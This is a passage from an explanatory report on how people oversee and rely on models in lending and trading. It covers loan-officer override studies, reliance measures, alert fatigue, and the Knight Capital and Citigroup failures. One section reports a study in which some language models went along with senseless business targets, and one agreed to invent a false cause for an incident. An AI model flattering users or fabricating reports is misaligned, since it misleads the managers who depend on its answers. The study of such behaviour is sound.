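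Suppliers also used the slider to compete. When several suppliers wanted the same customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks but received more orders afterwards. A model trained only to predict late payment would score these decisions as mistakes because it leaves out the extra sales, which the supplier may have judged to be worth the risk.

This design misses fewer outcomes than a study of approvals and refusals, because a supplier that reduces a customer's credit line can still see whether the customer pays. The experiment was short, though, and the researchers could not observe individual lenders' pay incentives. One measure of success was customers' later credit scores, which are also a model's output. Costello also served on the platform's advisory board.

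### Officers who decide after the AI

The most detailed study of overrides comes from a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, which has tried three arrangements. Officers made all the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then had officers make the final decisions with the AI's advice. New regulations had capped its interest rates, which limited how much more the AI could charge riskier borrowers, and the company wanted a wider range of customers. The three periods can't be compared fairly, because the market had changed and the officers in the third period were not those from the first.

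*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI uses more than 20,000 variables and methods such as XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. It recommends approving or refusing each loan, and in either case recommends an amount, an interest rate and a term. A randomly assigned officer then talks online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who prepared the application. The officer sets the final terms and must write down the reasons.

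The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that officers approved. Officers also approved larger loans at lower interest rates than the AI recommended, averaging 161,846 yuan at 14.5% compared with 126,947 yuan at 18.2%.

Chen and colleagues estimate that officers increased profit on 57% of loans, with a mean and median gain across all loans of 0.2% of the amount borrowed. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, so the average does not reliably predict the effect on any single loan.

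### What would the AI have earned?

Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the company would have earned by following the AI. In their worked example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, and the company made a profit of 5,933 yuan. The researchers assume that the borrower would have drawn half as much with half the limit, which gives a profit of 3,491 yuan on the AI's terms. They credit the officer with the difference, which is 2.4% of the 100,000 yuan drawn.

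But the AI's terms earned more per yuan lent, 7.0% compared with 5.9%. If the company had lent the other 50,000 yuan to a similar borrower on the same terms, it would have earned 1,049 yuan more than it would have on the officer's loan. The officer's larger loan therefore helped only if the money would otherwise have been idle or earned much less.

Another assumption is that the borrower would have been equally likely to default on the terms the AI recommended. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu calls this the most troubling assumption. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower defaults because of the larger debt, the calculation counts the AI's smaller loan as a default too, so the most harmful overrides look less harmful than they were.

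Chen and colleagues reply that their main findings hold among borrowers who did not default. They also say the company rarely loses the principal. Its debt collectors contact borrowers' relatives and business associates, the company sues if that fails, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. The study therefore mostly measures whether officers earned more interest, and provides little evidence on whether they could spot people who would never repay. The results may not apply in countries where borrowers can go bankrupt.

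### Soft information, incentives and fatigue

The study's main purpose was to find when officers do better or worse than their average. The table uses figures from the paper and from Chen and colleagues' slides. Each number is the difference in the officer's contribution to profit between loans with the condition and loans without it, in percentage points of the amount borrowed. An asterisk marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

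| Condition | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer's notes mention family support | +0.46 | +0.20* | +0.79 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Notes discuss business prospects | +0.22 | +0.02* | +0.47 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15* |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31* |
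| Employee who prepared the application is in a remote area | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20* |
| Officer is behind the usual pace of approvals that day | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
| Officer approves the loan in the busiest hours | −0.23 | 0.00* | −0.60 |
| Officer approves the loan around a public holiday | −0.39 | −0.22* | −0.85 |

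Officers added more to the model's recommendation when they had learned something in conversation. One wrote that a borrower's son supported the business and might help with repayment. Another explained that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished.

Loan officers improved less on the model's recommendation when they had a personal tie to the borrower or a target to meet. The company encouraged competition by showing each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Loans from remote areas may have done worse because officers seldom visited the employees who prepared applications there, and so had less chance to catch misleading ones.

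Chen and colleagues attribute the results for borrowers with other loans, and for repeated document requests, to algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgment over a model that performs at least as well. One officer told them that, after more than ten years of experience, "we have better judgement than the model." But neither measure shows what the officer thought of the AI. A borrower with several debts may be harder for a person to assess, and an officer may ask for a bank statement because something in the conversation seemed inconsistent.

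The evidence on fatigue is also indirect. The researchers did not measure how tired anyone was, and officers might save certain kinds of cases for certain hours. All these conditions together leave most of the differences between loans unexplained. Regressions that use one condition at a time explain only 1% to 2% of the variation in the officers' contribution.

The findings on incentives are more robust than those on soft information. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis, assuming that a borrower would have drawn the same amount under the AI's limit if the limit allowed it. All three measures of poor incentives still had a clear negative effect, but only two of the five measures of soft information (the four in the table and the length of the officer's notes) still had a positive one. Much of the apparent value of soft information may therefore come from officers lending more to people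 they thought well of.

### What a sample of approved loans leaves out

Chinese privacy law does not allow the company to keep information about applicants it refused, so the study covers only approved loans. Chen and colleagues say this doesn't affect their conclusions. According to the company, officers rarely refuse someone the AI has approved, so in nearly all the missing cases both refused the applicant and the officer didn't change the outcome.

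Liu accepts this argument for the average effect but not for the conditions that change it. Suppose two applicants each have a son who promises to help with repayment. The officer believes one son and approves the loan, but doubts the other and refuses. Only the approved applicant enters the data. The +0.46 figure therefore applies only to family support that convinced an officer, and a company that told officers to give more weight to family support might gain less.

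Liu expects the missing refusals to make soft information look more useful than it is. He thinks they may also make personal ties and targets look less harmful than they are, because pressure to approve brings in weak loans while stricter officers' refusals are missing. He suggests that the company count how often officers refuse applicants the AI approved. He would worry little if this happened in under 5% of cases, but at 20% to 30% he would be much more cautious about the results.

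### A new way to pay the officers

Until July 1, 2024, officers' bonuses did not explicitly depend on loan quality. From that date, the company based half of each officer's evaluation on how many loans they approved and half on the default rate of the loans they had approved over the previous 12 months.

Afterwards, as the table shows, family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and the harm from shared origins and remote areas mostly disappeared. The harm from falling behind the usual pace grew, perhaps because the number of approvals still counted for half. Officers also did worse in the busiest hours and with borrowers who had other loans. Chen and colleagues suggest that having to worry about quality made the work more tiring and led officers to rely less on the AI.

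The company changed the rule for everyone at once, so there was no comparison group. The officers had also gained six months of experience, and around the same time the company separated the loan department from the department that brings in applications. The new rule plausibly explains the smaller effect of personal ties, but other changes could have contributed.

### When officers can see the model's reasons

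*The Power of Disagreement*, by Tian Lu of Arizona State University and co-authors, describes a field experiment that tested whether loan officers make better decisions about when to override a model if they know why it made its recommendation. The researchers varied whether officers could see the main factors behind the recommendation. In the ASU News interview *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the model was already highly accurate, so following it was usually the right choice.

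Seeing the factors behind the model's recommendation made evaluators' disagreements with it more useful, though not much more frequent. Evaluators did best when they overrode the model because the factors seemed to contradict each other. For example, an evaluator might question a refusal if the factors behind it included a steady income and no missed payments. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with the model too often.

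Lu says that the evaluators rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. He gives no figures for these effects in the interview. He also doesn't explain how the researchers knew which rejected applicants would have repaid, and the claim about good borrowers depends on that. The direction of the result is plausible, but a lender couldn't use it to decide how much to spend on explanations.

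Explanations may also work better when the officer has other information to compare them with. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, another field experiment, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both extensive information about applicants and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias.

### Knowledge, pay and time

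A lender that refers hard cases to people needs to know why they are hard. Some are hard because the file contains many relevant numbers, as when a borrower has a past bankruptcy, several debts and a large loan relative to their income. People did worse than the system with such borrowers in the American car-loan experiment, and the Zhejiang officers did worse than usual with borrowers who had several debts. Other cases are hard because there is little data, as with small private companies that have no public accounts. The suppliers who had a slider did better with those companies. In the pandemic the programs had plenty of data, but past incomes and credit scores had become less reliable predictors.

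Models can acquire some of what officers know. The suppliers with a slider had no advantage on private companies that used social media, perhaps because the platform had already gathered enough other data about them. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on 2,000 examples to classify the Zhejiang officers' notes. A lender could feed the same notes into its credit model, but an officer who was behind on approvals would then have a reason to write flattering ones. None of these studies tested a current language-model agent, which would read such notes far better than BERT and might conduct part of the interview.

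Paying officers by the number of loans encourages them to approve too many. Paying them only for low default rates could lead them to approve too few, because they can reduce defaults by refusing every doubtful applicant. The lender would see the lower default rate but not the good customers it had lost. A lender that rewards low default rates therefore needs some check on refusals, such as a second officer who reviews a random sample of them.

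Interviews also take time, and many reveal nothing that changes the decision. On a loan of 160,000 yuan that the borrower draws in full, the estimated gain associated with family support is about 740 yuan. Officers recorded such support on only 12.7% of approved loans, so the average gain is a little over 90 yuan per approved loan. That average doesn't account for the half-hour interviews that ended in refusal. A lender could get more from the same hours by sending officers the applications in which something needs explaining, such as a lawsuit or a sudden jump in cash flow. The officers Liu studied already focused their effort this way to some extent, since they gathered more soft information after seeing a striking figure.

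## Do people rely on models too much or too little?

People rely on models both too much and too little, sometimes in the same task. Someone who relies on a model well follows it when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong. Most experiments measure how far people move towards a model's advice on average, which doesn't show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

### Measuring reliance

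Researchers usually ask for an estimate, show the person some advice and then ask again. They calculate

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An analyst who expects a share to reach $100, sees a model's forecast of $120 and settles on $108 has given the advice a weight of 8/20, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the analyst ignored the model, and a weight of 1 means the analyst adopted its forecast.

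Whether a weight of 0.4 is too high or too low depends on the case. In the earlier example of the retailer's shares, it would have been too low, because the right weight for the model was 0.68.

People's average reliance on a model can also look sensible even when their individual choices are bad. Suppose three analysts expect each of two shares to reach $100, and a model forecasts $120 for both. The first share ends at $120 and the second at $100.

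| Analyst | Final estimate, first share | Final estimate, second share | Average weight of advice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model only when it is right | $120 | $100 | 0.5 | $0 |
| Always moves halfway | $110 | $110 | 0.5 | $10 |
| Follows the model only when it is wrong | $100 | $120 | 0.5 | $20 |

The measure also can't be calculated when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero, and it doesn't suit yes-or-no decisions. For those, researchers often count how many final choices match the advice, which can mislead in the same way. In *The Effects of Discontinuing Machine Learning Decision Support* (Bauer, Nofer and colleagues, 2022), people chose between a risky and a safe investment with help from a model that was right 84.8% of the time. Participants made the better choice 71.7% of the time, so they would have done better by always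 following the model.

Participants overruled about a fifth of the model's predictions. With only two options, overruling a prediction is correct exactly when the prediction is wrong. The figures therefore imply that out of every 100 predictions, participants relied on the model too little in about 17 cases, where they overruled a correct prediction, and too much in about 11, where they followed a wrong one. They overruled only about 4 wrong predictions.

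### When people ignore good advice

The best-known evidence that people rely on models too little is *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. People who had watched a model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The model's mistakes put them off more than a person's mistakes did.

In 2009, Önkal and co-authors found a similar reluctance with stock price forecasts. They gave everyone the same forecasts but told some people that these came from a human expert and others that they came from a statistical model. People adjusted their own forecasts more when they thought the advice came from the expert. The quality of the advice can't explain this difference, but the comparison doesn't show which group adjusted by the right amount.

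Logg, Minson and Moore found nearly the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Ordinary people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, which made them less accurate.

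These findings are compatible because the experiments set up different comparisons. Dietvorst and his co-authors let people see the model make mistakes. Önkal's participants compared a model with an expert, while most of Logg's compared an algorithm with people who had no special knowledge. An experienced portfolio manager who has seen a model lose money is more like the people who relied on models too little.

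How much people rely on algorithms also depends on the stakes and the task. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Filiz and colleagues in which 71% of participants chose the algorithm for less serious decisions but only 51% for more serious ones. It also cites Castelo and colleagues, who found that consumers give less weight to algorithms on tasks that seem subjective, even where algorithms often do better than people.

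### When people stop checking

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) is the standard example of relying too much on a model. Recruiters who screened job applications with a better AI put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with a worse one.

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without enough checking, including when it is wrong. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence from aviation, medicine and industrial control rooms and found the bias even among trained experts.

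People are most likely to stop checking a model's output when the work is repetitive and the model is usually right, as when an underwriter is late in a long day of similar applications. The same underwriter might ignore the model on one very large loan, where a mistake would be memorable. Training staff to trust the model more, or less, would correct one of these problems and make the other worse. Showing staff the model's reasons, as in Lu's experiment with loan evaluators, could help them decide case by case whether to trust it.

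### A banker between the AI and the customer

Customers also have to decide how far to trust advice that a model helped produce. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans.

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans. It predicted defaults from seven facts about each loan, such as its size, its interest rate and the borrower's income, and it was right 73% of the time. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed 10 loans, saw the network's risk rating and then made a final recommendation, which could earn them €10 if it was correct.

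The bankers used their own judgment, and their final recommendations matched the AI's only 70% of the time. Those recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only 27 bankers, the test could have missed a small drop in accuracy, but it found no sign of a large one.

That autumn the researchers recruited 137 customers in two branches and dropped seven who gave the same answer for every loan. For each of 10 loans, each of the remaining 130 customers received €100 and decided whether to invest it, once before and once after seeing advice. The researchers would pay at least one in ten customers according to one of their decisions. They randomly assigned customers to three groups.

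| Source that customers heard about | Real source | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | The AI | 45 |
| A banker who worked with an AI | Bankers who worked with the AI | 42 |
| A banker | Bankers who worked with the AI | 43 |

The third group received the same advice as the second group but wasn't told that an AI was involved. The study therefore can't show whether a banker with an AI gives better advice than a banker alone.

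For each loan, the second and third groups saw the recommendation that bankers had made most often. That recommendation and the AI's were each right for seven of the 10 loans. This makes the customer groups easier to compare, but customers at a real branch would get one banker's opinion, which would vary more.

Yang and colleagues found that final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker with an AI than when it came from the AI alone, after adjusting for differences in customers and advice. On the four loans for which both groups saw identical advice, the rates were 79% with the banker and 68% with the AI alone. The effect was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for safer ones, though the latter was not statistically significant.

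Customers with the banker's advice also earned more. The paper reports a 45% higher final payoff, but that figure comes from a calculation with logarithms in which a total loss counts very heavily. If a defaulted loan paid nothing, avoiding such a loss on eight more loans in every 100 would produce the same figure but raise the average payoff by only about €8 for every €100.

### Why emotional trust may explain it

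Yang and colleagues reject the explanation that customers followed the banker because they expected a person and an AI to give better advice together. Customers who heard only about a banker followed the advice about 5 points more often than those who heard about both. Given the margin of error, mentioning the AI could have increased how often customers followed the advice by at most about 2 points. However, the researchers also told the group that heard about both how accurate the AI was, and told the banker-only group about the banker's experience.

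The researchers then ran an online experiment in 2024 with 100 German speakers and analyzed data from 87 of them. Everyone saw the same advice and was told that it was right about 70% of the time. Participants followed it in 71% of decisions when it came from a banker with an AI and in 65% when it came from an AI. After adjustments, the difference was 7 percentage points. Before learning who would advise them, participants guessed that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time.

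Participants also rated their trust in the adviser's competence (cognitive trust) and how comfortable they felt relying on the adviser (emotional trust). Among people who were unsure of their first decisions, a banker's involvement raised emotional trust, and this increase accounted for about 4 points of the extra agreement with the advice. The researchers found no such pattern for cognitive trust, for disappointment in the adviser's accuracy, or for a wish to share responsibility.

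The evidence against an expected gain in quality is stronger than the evidence for emotional trust. Participants rated their trust after making their final decisions, so some may have reported trusting an adviser because they had just followed the advice. Their answers to the questions about cognitive trust were also inconsistent, which makes cognitive trust harder to rule out.

A bank could use a human banker's persuasive effect to help or harm customers. In HEC Paris' *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), Cathy Yang said that a human in the loop "can be a strategic advantage". But the banker made the advice more persuasive without making it more accurate. Three of the 10 recommendations were wrong, and a customer who trusts the banker more has less reason to question those three. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about poor advice.

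### Why accurate help can mean more work

A model can increase the work people do even if they use it sensibly. *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023) studies a decision maker with limited attention who weighs the value of thinking harder against the mental effort. The machine's information is accurate but sometimes incomplete, and it takes no effort to absorb.

Suppose a bank employee has a few seconds to review each of 1,000 payments, 20 of which are fraudulent. With so little time and so few frauds, the employee may reasonably approve them all, which takes almost no thought but misses all 20 frauds. Now suppose a model correctly clears 900 payments but can't classify the other 100, which include all 20 frauds. Each of those 100 has a 20% chance of being fraudulent, so it is worth studying. If the employee catches 15 frauds and wrongly blocks eight legitimate payments,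 total errors fall from 20 to 13. But the employee has worked harder, and approving everything would have blocked no legitimate payments.

The mathematical model gives the same pattern in general. Machine input always makes decisions more accurate overall, but it can increase one type of error, such as false alarms. It also increases mental effort when people are most pressed for time or are doing several things at once. ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023) points out that this is when managers are most tempted to bring in AI to save work. When the machine mostly confirms what people already expected, they make fewer errors of every type and need less effort.

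These results assume that people know what the machine can do. A bank could test the results by measuring how long staff spend on each case before and after it introduces a model, and by counting false alarms separately from missed frauds.

### When a better AI makes results worse

Qi and Wang drop the assumption that people judge the AI correctly. In their model, a worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker then reviews the result. Setting up takes t₀ hours and review takes t hours. The AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α is how well scale turns into success at this task. If the AI fails, the worker fixes the project with probability 1 − e^(−t). In C hours, the expected number of successful projects is

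(1 − e^(−αs − t)) · C / (t + t₀).

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker chooses t to maximize this number, but may be wrong about α. The table assumes one hour of setup, 100 hours of work and a worker who thinks α is three times its true value.

| AI's real success rate | Rate the worker believes | Hours of review per project | Successful projects | Successful projects with a correct belief |
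|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 27% | 0.66 | 32.2 | 33.4 |
| 20% | 49% | 0.05 | 22.6 | 35.6 |
| 30% | 66% | 0 | 30.0 | 38.5 |
| 50% | 88% | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI's success rate rises from 10% to 20%, the worker almost stops reviewing and completes fewer successful projects than with no AI, because the AI's improvement falls far short of replacing the lost effort. Once the AI succeeds half the time, review here is no longer worth the time, and the mistaken belief does no harm.

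Qi and Wang prove that when workers overestimate an AI by more than a certain amount, a better AI can make results worse. When workers underestimate the AI, they waste time reviewing too much, but a better AI never makes results worse.

The model assumes that a failed project wastes only time. A bank that approves a bad loan also loses money, so it would lose more from too little review than the table suggests. The results for the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study are consistent with the prediction that people with a better AI can do worse, but no one has fitted the formula to data from their work or from any financial firm.

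Qi and Wang give reasons why people may not correct their beliefs about AI with experience. New AI systems arrive within months of each other, and each one is good at some tasks and bad at others. People also often find out whether the AI was right only if they follow its advice, just as a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now out of date, but the experiment shows that people don't always learn how much a tool helps by using it for real work.

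A firm's interests can also differ from the worker's. If the firm pays for the AI on every project and the worker doesn't, the firm would prefer fewer projects with more review. A worker who slightly underestimates the AI may therefore suit the firm better than one who judges it correctly. But some firms rate employees on how much they use AI, and Qi and Wang argue that this encourages employees to overestimate it.

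### Learning with a model's help

People who lean on a model may never learn to do the task themselves. To test this, Bauer and colleagues recruited 291 people in Britain in October 2021 and had each play 12 rounds of an investment game, with five decisions per round. Before each decision, participants saw tips from four fictional experts, whose reliability depended on whether the economy was good or bad. Participants didn't know the pattern, but they saw the right answer after every decision and could earn more by working the pattern out.

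About half the participants also saw the model's prediction during the first six rounds. The researchers then removed it without warning.

| Share of decisions that were correct | Rounds 1–6 | Rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who started with the model | 71.7% | 61.9% |
| Participants who never had it | 60.2% | 65.1% |

The people without a model improved from 56% in the first round to 64% in the sixth. Those with a model also improved, but apparently because they followed it more often. They didn't get better at spotting its mistakes, and if anything they overruled fewer of its wrong predictions over time.

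These participants had no skill to lose, so the experiment shows that a model can hinder learning. Bauer and colleagues cite older studies of conventional software as evidence that people can also lose skills they already have. In one, from 2018, accountants at an IT company had relied on a program that automated the accounts for fixed assets such as equipment. Their loss of skill became obvious when the company took the program away.

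Losing the model did modest harm in the experiment. The model added 11.5 points while people had it, and removing it left them 3.2 points behind, so they would have to go without it for more than three and a half times as long as they had it to cancel the benefit. The gap also narrowed within a few rounds. But a fund or bank is most likely to lose a model's help when conditions change and the model's predictions stop working, as happened to some car lenders' automated systems in the pandemic. Mistakes can be unusually expensive then, and staff may not have time to catch up.

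Seeing the model fail early may protect people's learning. By chance, the model's first prediction was wrong for 12% of the people who had it. They then overruled it in 26% of decisions, compared with 20% for the others who had it, and did only slightly worse while they were using it. After it was gone, they were right 65.4% of the time, about as often as people who had never had it, while the others were right 61.4% of the time. This group had only about 18 people, and the statistical evidence for the difference was weak. If the result holds up, overruling a model more often after seeing it fail, which Dietvorst and his co-authors describe as a harmful bias, could also help beginners learn. A firm could get the same benefit by having trainees do some cases without the model, or write down their own answer before they see its prediction.

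### When the model agrees with the user

A language model's answer can change to suit the person asking, a problem that credit scores don't have. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on three business problems, each with a flaw in the manager's instructions.

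| Flaw in the instructions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek 3.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A product meant for the whole world counts as widely adopted with 100 users | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Challenged |
| Move half the customers from bottles to tubes without selling fewer bottles | Noted the flaw but complied | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |
| Invent a cause for an incident to meet a client's deadline | Challenged | Challenged | Accepted | Challenged |

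Three of the four models refused to invent a cause, but not all of those three objected to the absurd sales target. Failing to object is the milder flaw, but it may be more dangerous in practice, because a manager who has set a senseless target may sincerely want to know whether it makes sense, whereas one who asks for a false report knows what they are doing.

The test has only one problem for each kind of flaw, so it can't rank the models reliably, and newer versions have since replaced those models. It also doesn't show whether managers would have noticed what the models did. A model may accept a strange target because it is following an instruction rather than because it tends to give answers that please the manager, but the manager gets the same bad plan either way.

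Another result from the study suggests that managers would have trouble recognizing bad answers. Ozturk Birim and colleagues had Gemini answer 30 business problems, first with vague or contradictory instructions and then with instructions that experts had clarified. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Clear instructions raised the score for respecting the problem's constraints from 3.2 to 4.5, but made no significant difference to how practical the recommendations seemed. A manager who judges answers by how practical they sound would therefore miss most of the difference.

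Flattery also makes reliance harder to measure, because the usual measure, weight of advice, can't be calculated when a model repeats the user's own forecast. An analyst who tells a model that a share should reach $100, and gets $100 back, hasn't changed the forecast but is probably more confident in it and may buy more shares. This could be one reason why the people in Ming's forecasting pilot who used a model to check their own guesses did so badly, though Ming did not test this. Analysts can reduce the risk by writing down their own forecast first and asking for the model's without revealing theirs.

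## What can a human overseer catch?

Human overseers can catch an error if they are watching where it appears, it looks wrong, and they have time to act. They tend to miss errors that happen in seconds, arrive among hundreds of false alarms, or look like normal output. Firms therefore also check a system before they use it, set limits that a computer enforces, and review the results afterwards. The best-documented failures of these checks happened at Knight Capital in 2012 and at Citigroup in London in 2022. Neither involved a machine learning model, so only some of their lessons apply to such models.

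### Four times to check

| Kind of oversight | What the overseer sees | Time to act | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation before use | The design, the data and test results | Weeks or months | Faults that appear only in new conditions, or when the model is connected to other systems |
| Hard limits on orders or loans | Nothing at the time; a person chose the limit earlier | None needed, because a program blocks the order | Bad decisions of a normal size |
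| Watching in real time | Positions, prices and alerts | Seconds or minutes | Faults that are too fast, or hidden among false alarms |
| Review afterwards | Profits, losses and defaults | Days for many trades, a year or more for loans | Errors with no visible outcome, such as refusing a good borrower |

A model is easiest to reject during validation, which is when the managers refused to trade on one that nobody could explain. American bank supervisors recommend "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes as criticism from experts who are independent of the model's builders and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

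A hard limit works without anyone's attention, but someone has to choose the number. A limit that is too low blocks legitimate business, while one that is too high blocks almost nothing.

Reviewing decisions afterwards can reveal errors that no limit would stop. The bank in the earlier example should refuse anyone whose probability of default is above 14.3%. Suppose its model estimates 12% for a group of borrowers whose true rate is 17%. Every loan to them looks acceptable but loses an expected 1.9 cents on the dollar. After 100 loans, the bank should see about 17 defaults instead of the predicted 12, which could be bad luck. After 1,000 loans, it should see about 170 instead of 120, which is almost certainly not luck. But borrowers take months to default, and the bank may keep making the same kind of loan in the meantime.

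### Why reviewers stop reading alerts

Real-time monitoring usually depends on alerts. Suppose a firm sends 10,000 orders a day, of which 10 are faulty, and an automatic check flags 90% of the faulty orders and 2% of the good ones. The check will raise 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones, so only about one alert in 23 is real. At two minutes each, the alerts take about seven hours to examine. A reviewer who dismissed them all unread would be right 96% of the time but would miss every fault. This experience encourages reviewers to distrust the machine's warnings, which is the opposite of automation bias.

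A check that catches fewer faults can therefore be more useful. The table is based on a hypothetical reviewer who can properly examine 50 alerts a day and picks 50 at random if there are more.

| Faulty orders flagged | Good orders flagged | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Faults the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 209 | 9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 59 | 9 | 7.6 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 17 | 7 | 7.0 |

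A firm can also sort alerts so that people see the highest-value orders first. The monitoring tool at Citigroup's London trading firm did not do this in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. The tool did not show that the two orders belonged together. Staff saw the alert for the purchase and resent 2 million shares of it, but didn't see the alert for the sale until the closing auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million.

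### Knight Capital: 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details here come from *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, and reused a switch that had once turned on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it had also moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, without testing the function again. The failure then unfolded as follows:

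1. From July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages, but a technician missed one of eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.
2. On August 1, from 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.
3. The market opened at 9:30. The eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because nothing told it to stop.
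4. Senior staff saw a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, raise an alarm or block orders, and its figures lagged behind when trading was heavy.
5. Engineers searched for the fault while the program kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven good servers, and those servers started to run Power Peg too.

Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes. It ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions, and lost more than $460 million. If the positions had grown at a constant rate, they would have passed the account's $2 million limit in less than a second. No person could have reacted that fast, but a program could have, and Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

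Knight's staff couldn't catch the error by watching because the trading was too fast, but they had almost an hour and a half between the first email and the opening of the market. The SEC concluded that a second check of the installation, or a procedure for monitoring those emails, could have prevented the loss. Knight also had no rule about when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair it while the market was open.

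An earlier review could have helped as well. In October 2011 a trading desk mistakenly used test data for live prices, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the August 2012 losses. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

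### Citigroup: 711 warnings

On May 2, 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was a unit of a share index worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. A data feed was down, so the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to someone selling $58 million. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

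A window then opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest were soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. A soft block on the whole basket should have shown the basket's value, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the value could not be found. A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

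| Check | Value of orders it stopped |
|---|---|
| Hard blocks on individual orders | $248 billion |
| The trader's reading of the warnings and the final confirmation | None |
| Rejections because of missing data and closed markets | $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | $163 billion |
| Two teams that monitored trading | None |
| The trader's look at the desk's position | The remainder, after sales of $1.4 billion |

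The first monitoring team was on scheduled leave and had handed over to colleagues who normally watched orders from outside clients. Those colleagues received 284 alerts about very large orders within six seconds and did not pass them on. They telephoned other desks and searched the news to find out why European share prices were falling, without realizing that their own bank was the cause. A second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the trade.

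The Citigroup trader found the mistake by looking at a different system, where one number was more useful than the 711 messages had been. At 9:07, eleven minutes after sending the orders, the trader expected to see that the desk was $1.075 billion long, meaning it would gain if shares rose. Instead it was $800 million short, and the short position was growing. The ship's plotter in Hutchins's research also caught bad bearings by seeing them in a different form.

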